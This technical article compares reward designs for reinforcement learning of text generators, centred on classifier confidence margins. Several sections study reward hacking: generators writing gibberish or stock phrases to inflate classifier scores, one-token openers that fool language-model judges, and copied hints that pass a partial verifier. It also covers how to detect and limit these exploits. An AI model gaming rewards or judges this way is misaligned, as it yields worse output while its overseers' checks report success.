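An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives for finding such examples among images. They built their attacks on the most effective one, which for a target label $t$ is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

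The attack minimizes $f$. The inner expression is the negative of the logit margin over the runner-up, so the attack raises the same quantity that a logit-margin reward measures. It stops when the margin reaches $\kappa$.

Both objectives also penalise moving away from a starting point. The attack minimises the distance from the original image plus $c \cdot f$, while the generator maximises the margin minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting model. Dividing the generator's objective by $\beta$ gives the same trade-off, with $1/\beta$ in place of $c$. A weak KL penalty therefore corresponds to a large $c$, which allows the attack to change the image a lot.

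Carlini and Wagner also tried the probability margin, but the attack was much weaker. On handwritten digits with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, it succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range, while the logit margin always succeeded. They explain the difficulty using a closely related objective, one half minus the target's probability. Near the original image the probability is almost flat, so the weight $c$ on the objective has to be enormous to start the search, and it is then far too large once the slope steepens. The same saturation also slows training that doesn't exploit the classifier, and group normalisation removes much of it, so it is a poor safeguard.

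Unlike the image attack, which follows the classifier's gradient through the pixels, a generator receives only scores and can exploit only errors that it happens to sample. But the attack alters one image at a time, whereas a generator that finds a phrase the classifier scores too highly can use it after every input.

### What exploited text looks like

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their sentiment task, the generator produced gibberish. It continued all three book excerpts in their published samples with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave its texts average log odds of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. With an entropy bonus added, the generator still produced gibberish that scored about the same, and each sample contained the words "Love this ride".

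With the KL penalty, the text was fluent but sometimes read like a product review. In one excerpt, a character named Ailia looks up at a man and rises calmly to her feet. The classifier-trained generator continued with "I love this. I love this whole room." Such phrases are typical of text labeled positive, but they are out of place in fiction.

Language-model judges have similar weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser whose judge heavily weighted certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of those keywords. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a response containing only a colon or an opener such as "Thought process:" can get a favourable verdict, even from a judge that has the reference answer.

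Lost content is harder to spot because the result reads well. A formality classifier isn't given the original sentence, so it can't penalise a rewrite for leaving something out. Deleting a clause may raise the margin, since a shorter sentence is less likely to contain an informal word. One rewrite changed the singer Omarion's name to "Omar" and still had a perfect formality score.

### Dialect and topic

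A generator can also raise its score by avoiding harmless features that correlate with the wrong label. Toxicity classifiers are the best-documented case. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used such classifiers to filter a language model's training data and output and to steer its writing. The model picked up the classifiers' errors in a similar way, although the researchers used neither reinforcement learning nor a confidence margin.

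Welbl and colleagues' filters worked by the usual measures, and human raters agreed that the text was less toxic on average. But after strong filtering, most of the texts that still scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. With the strictest training filter, 30% of generated texts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, and text in African-American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several detoxified models on the same kinds of harmless text, and Welbl and colleagues say their finding on dialect is consistent with that paper.

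The form of the reward affects how strongly training would suppress such text. Suppose that mentioning a group lowers a harmless sentence's log odds of being non-toxic from 5 to 3.5, which is still a confident non-toxic rating. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible generator under a log-odds reward would make the sentence about 3 million times less likely with the mention than without it. Under a log-probability reward the factor is about 1.26, because that reward has almost levelled off at these log odds. This is another reason to prefer log probability for conditions such as the absence of insults.

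More recent work finds that generators also learn a judge's biases during reinforcement learning. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied language-model judges biased towards certain words or towards answers that praise themselves. On both of its datasets, the biased reward kept rising after a certain step while an unbiased reward fell or stalled. Two other settings showed no hacking. The proposed explanation is that the behaviour the judge overrated was too rare there for the generator to discover in the time available.

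### What subtracting the runner-up changes

The margin over the runner-up equals the smallest of the target's leads over the other labels, so an exploit has to separate the target from all of them. Here are three texts for a news classifier with "sports" as the target, with invented logits:

| Text | Logit for "sports" | Highest other logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear match report | 5 | 0 | 5 |
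| A jumble of sports and business keywords | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Gibberish that the classifier takes for sports | 12 | −2 | 14 |

A reward based on the "sports" logit alone would be higher for the jumble of keywords than for the match report. The margin corrects this because the keywords raise the "business" logit almost as much as the "sports" logit. The margin does not protect against the gibberish, which the classifier wrongly labels "sports" and which gets the highest reward of the three.

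If the margin is unbounded, the reward also keeps rising as the text becomes more exaggerated. With two labels, for example, a neutral continuation might have log odds of 0, a good positive one 3, and gibberish like that reported by Ziegler and colleagues 8.

| Reward | Gain from neutral to good | Further gain from good to gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Probability margin | 0.91 | 0.09 |
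| Log probability | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Under the logit margin, moving from good text to gibberish increases the reward more than learning the task did. Under the other two rewards, the increase is about a tenth as large as the one from learning the task, or less. Gibberish still scores higher than good text under all three, so training favors it unless another part of the objective counteracts this.

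### Rising reward, falling quality

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced RL4LMs, a library for training text generators with reinforcement learning. In one task, GPT-2 continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier provides the reward. Without a KL penalty, the generator easily reached a high reward, but its text had higher perplexity, meaning that an ordinary language model assigned it a lower probability. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is an early study of this conflict between reward and quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites it for the finding that the loss in true quality grows with stronger optimisation.

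Moya and colleagues built a task in which exploitation is easy to count. The generator, Qwen2-0.5B, must replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the program that provides the reward checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earns full reward. The researchers first trained the generator on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the program rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

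The reward was the same for correct answers and copied hints, so why did correctness fall? The share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If $p$ rises from 60% to 70% while $q$ rises from 50% to 65%, correct answers fall from 30% to 24.5%. Moya and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of training without sampling noise, $q$ grows whenever

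$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which the generator's weights must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours the exploit. The second is never negative and increases with $q$, so an exploit that is already common tends to spread faster. Because the hints were planted and the generator was shown demonstrations of copying, this tests the mechanism but does not show how often exploitation occurs in practice.

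Zhou found a similar divergence without planting anything. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20% and the wrong answers became more convincing. When the reward was instead a match with the true answer, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge caused the divergence.

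The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model was allowed to reason and started with 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points. A generator that already does the task well has less room to exploit the classifier, which is another reason to begin with supervised training.

Ziegler and colleagues used the two-label logit margin as the reward, so the gibberish their generator produced is direct evidence about margin rewards. Moya and colleagues instead used a reward of 1 or 0, and Zhou used a judge's decision to accept or reject. Ramamurthy and colleagues used a sentiment classifier's score. If that classifier had two labels, rewarding its probability would encourage the same text as rewarding its probability margin.

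### KL penalties and bounded rewards

A KL penalty works best against text that the starting model would almost never write. Suppose a generator always produces the same 24 nonsense tokens, each with a probability of $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, under the starting model. The log ratio in the penalty is then 240. If the nonsense gains 5 in log odds, that gain exceeds the penalty only when $\beta$ is below about 0.02. Working "I love this" into a story might have a log ratio of only 5 and gain 2 in log odds, which exceeds the penalty at any $\beta$ below 0.4. Increasing $\beta$ therefore removes gibberish long before stock phrases.

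Choosing $\beta$ in advance is difficult because the same value can lead to quite different amounts of drift in different runs. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and adjusted the penalty during training:

$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

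At each step, $\beta$ rises by up to 2% if the generator has drifted too far and falls by up to 2% if it has stayed too close.

In addition to a KL penalty, Ramamurthy and colleagues restricted the generator to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. A periodically updated copy of the generator supplies the probabilities. This combination balanced sentiment and fluency better than PPO did.

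A penalty for drift keeps text natural even when the reward is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues report a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Their instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, so the generator learned to write nothing else, though its prose stayed fluent. Direct Preference Optimization, the training method Zhou used, also has a built-in restraint on drift, but the convincing wrong answers still appeared.

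A bounded reward limits how much a generator can gain by exaggeration. Fu and colleagues found that PPO training on a raw preference score led to worthless responses, while training on the sigmoid of that score produced a clear improvement. But a bound doesn't correct errors in the rewards below it. Correctness fell almost to zero in the experiments by Moya and colleagues, even though their reward could not exceed 1.

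### Content terms, fluency terms and ensembles

A content or fluency term in the reward measures something the classifier does not. In style transfer, this can be the similarity between the rewrite and the original, and for the film review, it can be the text's probability under an ordinary language model. Ramamurthy and colleagues evaluate each task in their benchmark with several metrics so that exploiting one is not enough to score well.

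Each term added to the reward can be exploited in its own way. If the reward measures content by word overlap with the original and style by a classifier's margin, the generator may score highest by copying the sentence and inserting one formal word. When the terms are summed, an unbounded margin can also outweigh a large loss of content. A designer can prevent that by capping the margin, or by giving no style reward unless the content score passes a threshold.

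With an ensemble, the reward could be the average of several classifiers' margins, or the lowest. This helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three classifiers accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each classifier accepts half of all wrong answers, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5%. Instead, all three accept 36.5%, because they tend to make mistakes on the same answers. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept 73%.

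Zhou measured something similar with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one run, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 55%, although only the generator's own judge was used in training. When the three judges together supplied the reward, the share reached 73% by the end. Zhou summarizes earlier research as showing that ensembles of reward models reduce hacking but don't eliminate it.

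In a test on 128 problems, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. This requires a judge that can solve the task. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge got worse at assessing code when it had to write its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it could work for generators of hints or background facts but has no obvious counterpart for style.

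### Retraining, audits and early stopping

Retraining the classifier on the generator's own text addresses the cause of the exploitation, which is that the classifier is unfamiliar with that text. Ziegler and colleagues compared reward models that kept receiving new human judgments during training with ones that saw only the starting model's text. Raters preferred summaries from the generator trained with the updated reward model about 65% of the time. Updating made no difference when the task was to write positive or descriptive continuations, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

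"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that continuously retraining the reward model complicated the system and let poor labels through. The paper recommends working in batches instead, by training the generator against a frozen reward model, collecting judgments on its new texts, retraining the reward model, and repeating. A classifier's confidence margin can easily serve as the reward in this process, but the new labels have to come from people or another source that doesn't share the classifier's errors.

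Moya and colleagues instead used extra labels to audit whether accepted answers were actually correct, and added a correction that makes the wrong ones less likely. Before applying the correction, they removed the part of it that would change how fast the reward rises. In the digit task, this brought correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The method's guarantee assumes that the audits cover every exploit the generator uses. This is unrealistic for open-ended text, but the result with partial audits is encouraging.

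Early stopping requires nothing extra if the designer knows when to stop. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, the best time to stop depended on how common the exploit was at the start. When 10% of accepted answers were exploits, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined. At 50%, it declined from the beginning, so the best choice was not to train on that reward at all. When hacking began also varied widely in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so a fixed number of steps is a poor stopping rule.

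### Detecting exploitation

Training rewards alone can't show whether the accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove this by imagining two worlds with the same generator and reward program, but with wrong answers accepted in only one of them. The generator samples the same texts and gets the same rewards in both worlds, so the complete training logs are identical, and telling the worlds apart requires information that isn't in the logs.

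A second classifier that is not used in training is the easiest independent check to add. If its margin stops rising while the reward continues to climb, the generator is probably exploiting the first classifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found this pattern in medical and science tasks, where large gains in weak judges' scores did not carry over to the scores of stronger reference judges. It also proposes a measure based on the generator's log probabilities, which tracked the reference judges' scores and showed when the generator had stopped improving. The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that no such internal measure can work in every case, but this one may still be a useful early warning.

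Agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence than disagreement. When Zhou used three judges as the reward, a larger judge not used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial images with a large margin on one network could also fool a second network that had been hardened against attack. The second classifier should therefore differ from the first in training data as well as architecture.

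The second classifier also needs testing on examples its designers did not use to tune it. One judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

Perplexity catches gibberish but can miss the disappearance of a whole topic. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of texts, it raises the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$. A filter that rejects 99% of texts about actresses would raise the loss per token on a 100-token text about an actress by no more than 0.046, which is easy to overlook. Counting how often the generator mentions particular groups or topics before and after training is a more sensitive test.

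Human ratings are the best check, but people can be fooled too. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on human judgments, and the summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The researchers suspect that raters checked mainly for copying because it is quick to verify. They warn against evaluating a generator with the same group of people whose judgments trained it.

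The choice of texts that people see also matters. If 1% of a generator's texts contain an exploit, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including one. Welbl and colleagues showed raters more of the texts with high classifier scores, then weighted the results to correct for this. For a margin reward, the texts with the largest margins deserve the most attention. A designer can run this test before training by sampling 16 continuations of each review opening and asking people whether the one with the largest margin is the best.

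## How the margin compares with other reward designs

A margin reward requires either texts labelled for one property or a classifier already trained on such texts. Computing it takes one classifier call per generated text. It gives a fine-grained score for that property but doesn't measure the text's other qualities. Other rewards require different data, such as correct answers, reference texts or human comparisons, and fail in different ways.

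### Checking the answer

If a task has a definite answer, a program can compare the generator's answer with a reference and return 1 or 0. This check needs no training and takes little compute. When it is exact and complete, the generator can earn the reward only by being right. But the reward is coarse. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reference answer is 200, and answers of 199 and 1 both earn 0.

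A rule-based check also rejects right answers written in a form its rules don't cover. Yu and colleagues had people judge sampled answers to 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones, then measured how often each reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one (chance is 0.5). The rule-based check scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on the general questions. A verifier model, which is a language model trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent, scored 0.92 and 0.69.

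The proposed reward is the average probability that the generator gives to the reference answer's tokens after its reasoning, so it needs no verifier. It ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the verifier model did on both sets.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduce VeriFree, which uses the generator's probability of the whole reference answer as the reward. If only one wording counts as correct, this reward has the same average gradient as checking a sampled answer, and they prove that its gradient estimate is never noisier. For example, if the generator would give the right answer 30% of the time after a certain chain of reasoning, checking a sampled answer gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.46, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time.

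On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.2% when trained with VeriFree and 65.9% when trained with a verifier model. The scores were 63.5% and 63.0% at 4 billion parameters, and 46.9% and 47.0% at 1.7 billion. The verifier runs also penalised bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward's source.

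Yu and colleagues compared similar methods on the older Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward | Four general tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| Rule-based check | 54.7% | 52.6% |
| Verifier model | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| Probability of the whole answer (VeriFree) | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 56.1% | 53.6% |

In this table VeriFree does worse than the verifier model, whereas Zhou and colleagues found it equal or slightly better. The verifier-model and VeriFree systems also used their own training recipes. The comparison with the rule-based check is better matched, but RLPR discards questions whose rewards barely vary. Without that filter, RLPR's lead over the rule-based check shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.3 on TheoremQA and from 1.6 to 0.2 on Minerva, two of the seven tests. The filter may therefore explain much of the gain.

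Neither reward subtracts a score for a rival answer, because an open question has no fixed list of wrong answers. Liu and colleagues could use a margin for their background facts because they worked with multiple-choice questions, which have such a list. Rewards based on a reference answer also favour one wording. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers shorter than seven tokens, and their results improved slightly when they added equivalent wordings of mathematical answers.

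### Comparing with a reference text

For longer texts, the simplest reward is word overlap with a reference. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference continuation of the film review is "the first hour proved me wrong", then "the first hour proved me right" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83. The paraphrase "the opening hour changed my mind" shares only two and scores 0.33, so the version with the opposite meaning gets the higher reward. BERTScore penalizes paraphrases less because it compares words by vectors that represent their meaning in context.

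A model can also learn to grade a text against a reference. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model trained on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 for quality. PrefBERT takes the reference and the generated answer as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

The same work contains the most direct comparison of these rewards. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on open-ended questions and instructions, once with each of four rewards. The fourth was a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 80,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and people rated the answers to 150 prompts on the same scale.

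| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% | 180 |
| Preference model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% | 258 |

The preference model's scores rose with answer length, and by step 60 the generator was filling the 1,024 tokens it was allowed. GPT-4 rated the long answers favorably, but people did not. The long answers also added about ten hours to training.

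The evidence for PrefBERT is weaker than the table suggests. The four human raters were co-authors on the paper, although they did not know which model had written which answer. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is also lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6), which is impossible for an average, so at least one figure is wrong. If the dataset ratings are right, PrefBERT's lead is larger than the overall rating shows. Training with PrefBERT also raised the share of answers with headings, lists or similar formatting from 29% to 81%.

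### Preference models and three meanings of "margin"

A preference model gives each text one score, $r$. It learns from pairs in which a person preferred text $y_1$ to text $y_2$, and training makes the following probability high:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The difference in this formula is sometimes also called a margin, but it compares two texts, whereas a classifier margin compares two labels for one text. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use "confidence margin" in a third sense.

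| Kind of margin | What it subtracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier margin | Another label's score from the target's, for one text | "Positive" 2.0 minus "neutral" 1.0 |
| Preference difference | One text's score from another's | Review A 3.1 minus review B 1.9 |
| Reasoning margin | Confidence at worse points of one solution from confidence at better points | 0.75 minus 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues interrupt a model at several points in its reasoning and have it answer immediately, several times at each point. A point counts as better if at least half of its answers are right, and as worse otherwise. A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate how likely each unfinished solution is to succeed. The reward is 1 or −1 for the final answer, plus a multiple of the difference in average estimated confidence between better and worse points. On five mathematics benchmarks,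 this lowered the average calibration error from 13.0% with ordinary GRPO to 9.1%, while accuracy stayed about the same (61.8% against 62.1%). The method aims to make confidence reflect whether the reasoning is on the right track, which is a different goal from pushing text towards a label.

A designer can set a threshold directly on a classifier margin, but needs reference texts to set one on a preference model's scores because their zero point is arbitrary.

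In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model that comes close to comparing labels. Their generator explains its reasoning and then labels a text. In more than 75% of the answer pairs it produced, both answers had the same label, so a preference model trained on them learned mainly which explanation was better. Liao and colleagues instead trained on pairs in which one answer explained the right label and the other explained a wrong one. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved on ordinary preference training by an average of 0.69% across eight tasks and five base models.

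The main advantage of preference models is that people can compare texts for qualities that are hard to define as a label, such as helpfulness. If the goal is only a formal register, collecting comparisons is an expensive way to get what a classifier already provides. But a classifier can be a poor stand-in for human taste. People preferred Ziegler and colleagues' comparison-trained generator to a classifier-trained one 77% of the time.

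### Language-model judges and rubrics

A language-model judge needs no training data for the task, only a written description of what to look for. Designers often split the description into a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Suppose a medical answer should tell the reader to seek emergency care (weight 5), ask about current medication (3) and use plain language (2). If the judge marks only the first and third as met, the reward is 7/10. With these weights, the reward can take only seven values.

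Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, object that such a reward treats every word of a long answer alike. For each criterion the judge accepts, they use the gradient of the verdict's log probability to calculate how strongly each token influenced the verdict, then divide the criterion's reward among the tokens accordingly. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions with rubrics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with the undivided reward. The judge was a frozen copy of the generator from before this training, and a larger model graded the test answers.

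The same technique should work with a classifier margin, provided the designer has the classifier's weights. Words such as "superb" would get more of the credit than "the". But dividing the reward among words doesn't change the text's total reward, so it can't correct for a classifier that overrates the text.

Rubrics can cover far more than a label can, but scoring with them takes a lot of compute because each criterion needs a separate call. With ten criteria and eight sampled texts, one input requires 80 judgments from a language model, whereas a margin requires eight passes through a classifier that may be a hundredth of the size. Judges also have biases that a generator can exploit, such as favoring texts with keywords and stock openings.

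### A discriminator that keeps learning

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell human text from the generator's, and it continues to train as the generator improves. To encourage positive reviews, one would show it positive human reviews on one side and generated reviews on the other. Let $d(y)$ be the probability of text $y$ among the human examples and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the generator. With equally many texts from each source, a perfect discriminator's log odds that a text is human are

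$$m(y) = \log \frac{d(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The average of this margin over generated texts is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, d)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the generator reproduces the human distribution exactly. A frozen classifier's logit margin has no such maximum and can keep rising as reviews become more gushing.

Retraining the classifier also removes exploits. If the generator puts "I love this" into every review, the retrained classifier treats the phrase as a sign of generated text and rewards it less. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* retrains its style classifier in the same way.

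Training a discriminator alongside the generator has the drawback that the reward keeps changing. If the discriminator becomes too strong for the generator, it gives every generated text a probability near zero, and the differences between them become too small to learn from. If it is too weak, the generator can cycle through exploits. The generator can also lose variety, because it receives only a limited penalty for writing one common kind of positive review. The authorship judge in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* does much the same task as a discriminator, but it stays frozen, so training is steadier but the judge's weaknesses remain exploitable.

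### The designs side by side

| Reward | Data it needs | How finely it grades | What it misses | Typical exploit | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier margin | Labelled texts | Finely, until it saturates | Everything outside its labels | Stock phrases, exaggeration | One small-model call |
| Rule-based check | Correct answers | Right or wrong | Unexpected wordings, near misses | Gaps in the rules | Almost nothing |
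| Word overlap | Reference texts | Finely, but by wording | Paraphrase, reversed meaning | Generic text, copied phrases | Almost nothing |
| Learned similarity (PrefBERT) | Reference texts and quality ratings | Finely | Good answers unlike the reference | Formatting the raters liked | One small-model call |
| Preference model | Human comparisons | Finely, with no fixed zero | Qualities the raters overlooked | Length | One call to a medium or large model |
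| Judge with rubric | Written criteria | In steps | Qualities not in the rubric | Keywords, self-praise | One large-model call per criterion |
| Continually trained discriminator | Human examples of the target | Finely, but the scale shifts | Whether each text meets the condition | Brief, until retraining | One call plus constant retraining |
| Probability of a reference answer | Reference answers | Finely for short answers | Other correct wordings | Reasoning that merely makes the answer likely | One extra pass of the generator |

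### Combining the margin with other terms

Because a margin covers one property, designers usually add terms for content, fluency or length. The simplest combination is a sum. Here are three formal rewrites of an informal sentence, with invented scores:

| Rewrite | Style probability | Content score | Sum | Log odds plus content | Product | Style, if content is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
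| Formal, but mostly about something else | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 4.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fairly formal, most content kept | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Unchanged original | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −1.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sum ranks the first rewrite highest because its high style score makes up for the lost content. Using log odds makes this much worse, because the style term then ranges over several points while the content term can't exceed 1. The product and the threshold both rank the second rewrite highest. With a product, one moderate score can still partly make up for another, but a term close to zero makes the whole reward small. A threshold prevents this below the cutoff, but gives the generator no signal about how to reach it.

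Designers should not multiply margins directly, because the product of two negative margins is positive. A text with a style margin of −0.8 and a content margin of −0.5 would receive a reward of 0.40. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities, 0.10 and 0.25, gives a reward of 0.025.

When rewards are added together, each term's influence depends on how much it varies among the texts being compared. If the style margin has a standard deviation of 0.40 within a group, the content score has one of 0.05, and the two vary independently, content accounts for only 1.5% of the variance in the total, even with equal weights. Dividing each term by its standard deviation before adding them gives both the same influence, but it also magnifies the noise in a term that hardly varies. A standard deviation measured once over many inputs is therefore a safer divisor than one computed for each group.

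Yu and colleagues combined a rule-based check with their probability reward by adding the two advantages instead of the raw rewards. Compared with using the check alone, training on mathematics data with this combination raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered it on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%.

Liao and colleagues faced a mismatch in scale when they added a second preference model for the quality of explanations. The label reward $r_1$ settled around 5, while the explanation reward $r_2$ stayed within 1. They capped the first:

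$$r = \min(r_1, \lambda) + r_2$$

Both terms can raise the total until $r_1$ reaches $\lambda$, after which only a better explanation can. The same cap suits a logit margin. A designer might choose $\lambda = 3$, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.95 with two labels.

Length penalties also need a limit. In the verifier runs that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, an answer lost 0.05 for each token it was longer or shorter than the reference, up to a maximum of 0.5. A correct answer that was far too long therefore still earned 0.5, more than a wrong answer of the ideal length. Without the limit, a correct answer 30 tokens too long would lose 1.5, and the generator would earn more by giving a short wrong answer.

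### Selecting the best of several texts

The same classifier can improve text without training the generator. In best-of-$n$ selection, the generator writes $n$ texts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so with two labels the probability, the log probability and the logit margin all select the same text. Selection also limits drift automatically, because the KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 3.2 for $n = 64$.

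How well best-of-$n$ sampling works depends on how often the generator already produces the wanted text. If a share $q$ of its texts qualify, the chance that at least one of $n$ does is $1 - (1-q)^n$. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this with frozen classifiers for sentiment and toxicity in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*. The toxicity test targeted toxic text, so it tested steering towards a rare label.

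| Texts sampled | Target sentiment | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.7% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 33.8% |

These figures fit the formula closely for $q$ of about 11% and 0.6%. For the rare label, even 64 attempts usually fail.

Dang and colleagues get better results by selecting among drafts before they are finished. Their generators are diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the system estimates the final reward of every unfinished draft, drops poor drafts and copies promising ones. With 16 drafts, their best setting produced toxic text 91.1% of the time, against 11.4% for best-of-16. With four drafts, the rate was 1.4%, no better than simple selection.

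Best-of-16 selection generates 15 extra texts for every request, whereas training does its sampling once. A training run that samples two million texts, as in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, would therefore match selection's extra sampling after about 133,000 requests. Including the computation for the training updates raises that number.

### Steering each word

Classifier-guided decoding adjusts the generator's probabilities while it writes. By Bayes' rule, the right adjustment is to multiply each possible next token's probability by the chance that the finished text will have the target label. Suppose the next word of the film review is "superb", "dull" or "long":

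| Next word | Generator's probability | Chance of a positive review | Product | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 47% |
| dull | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 4% |
| long | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 49% |

If the values in the third column are exact, this method samples from the starting model conditioned on the label. The same distribution is the optimum of training with log probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$. The third column is hard to compute because each value is an average over every way the review could continue.

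Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, make this average computable by simplifying both models. To look ahead, they replace the generator with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that moves from one hidden state to the next with each token. Their classifier gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights, so it ignores word order and can't tell "good, not dull" from "dull, not good". This is a serious limitation for sentiment but a smaller one for toxicity, because single words often determine whether a text is toxic.

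The table compares methods for keeping GPT-2 Large from writing toxic text when it continues 10,000 prompts. The first column of figures gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. Variety is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

| Method | Toxic | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.86 |
| GeDi (guided decoding) | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
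| DExperts (guided decoding) | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.78 |
| TRACE (guided decoding) | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.85 |

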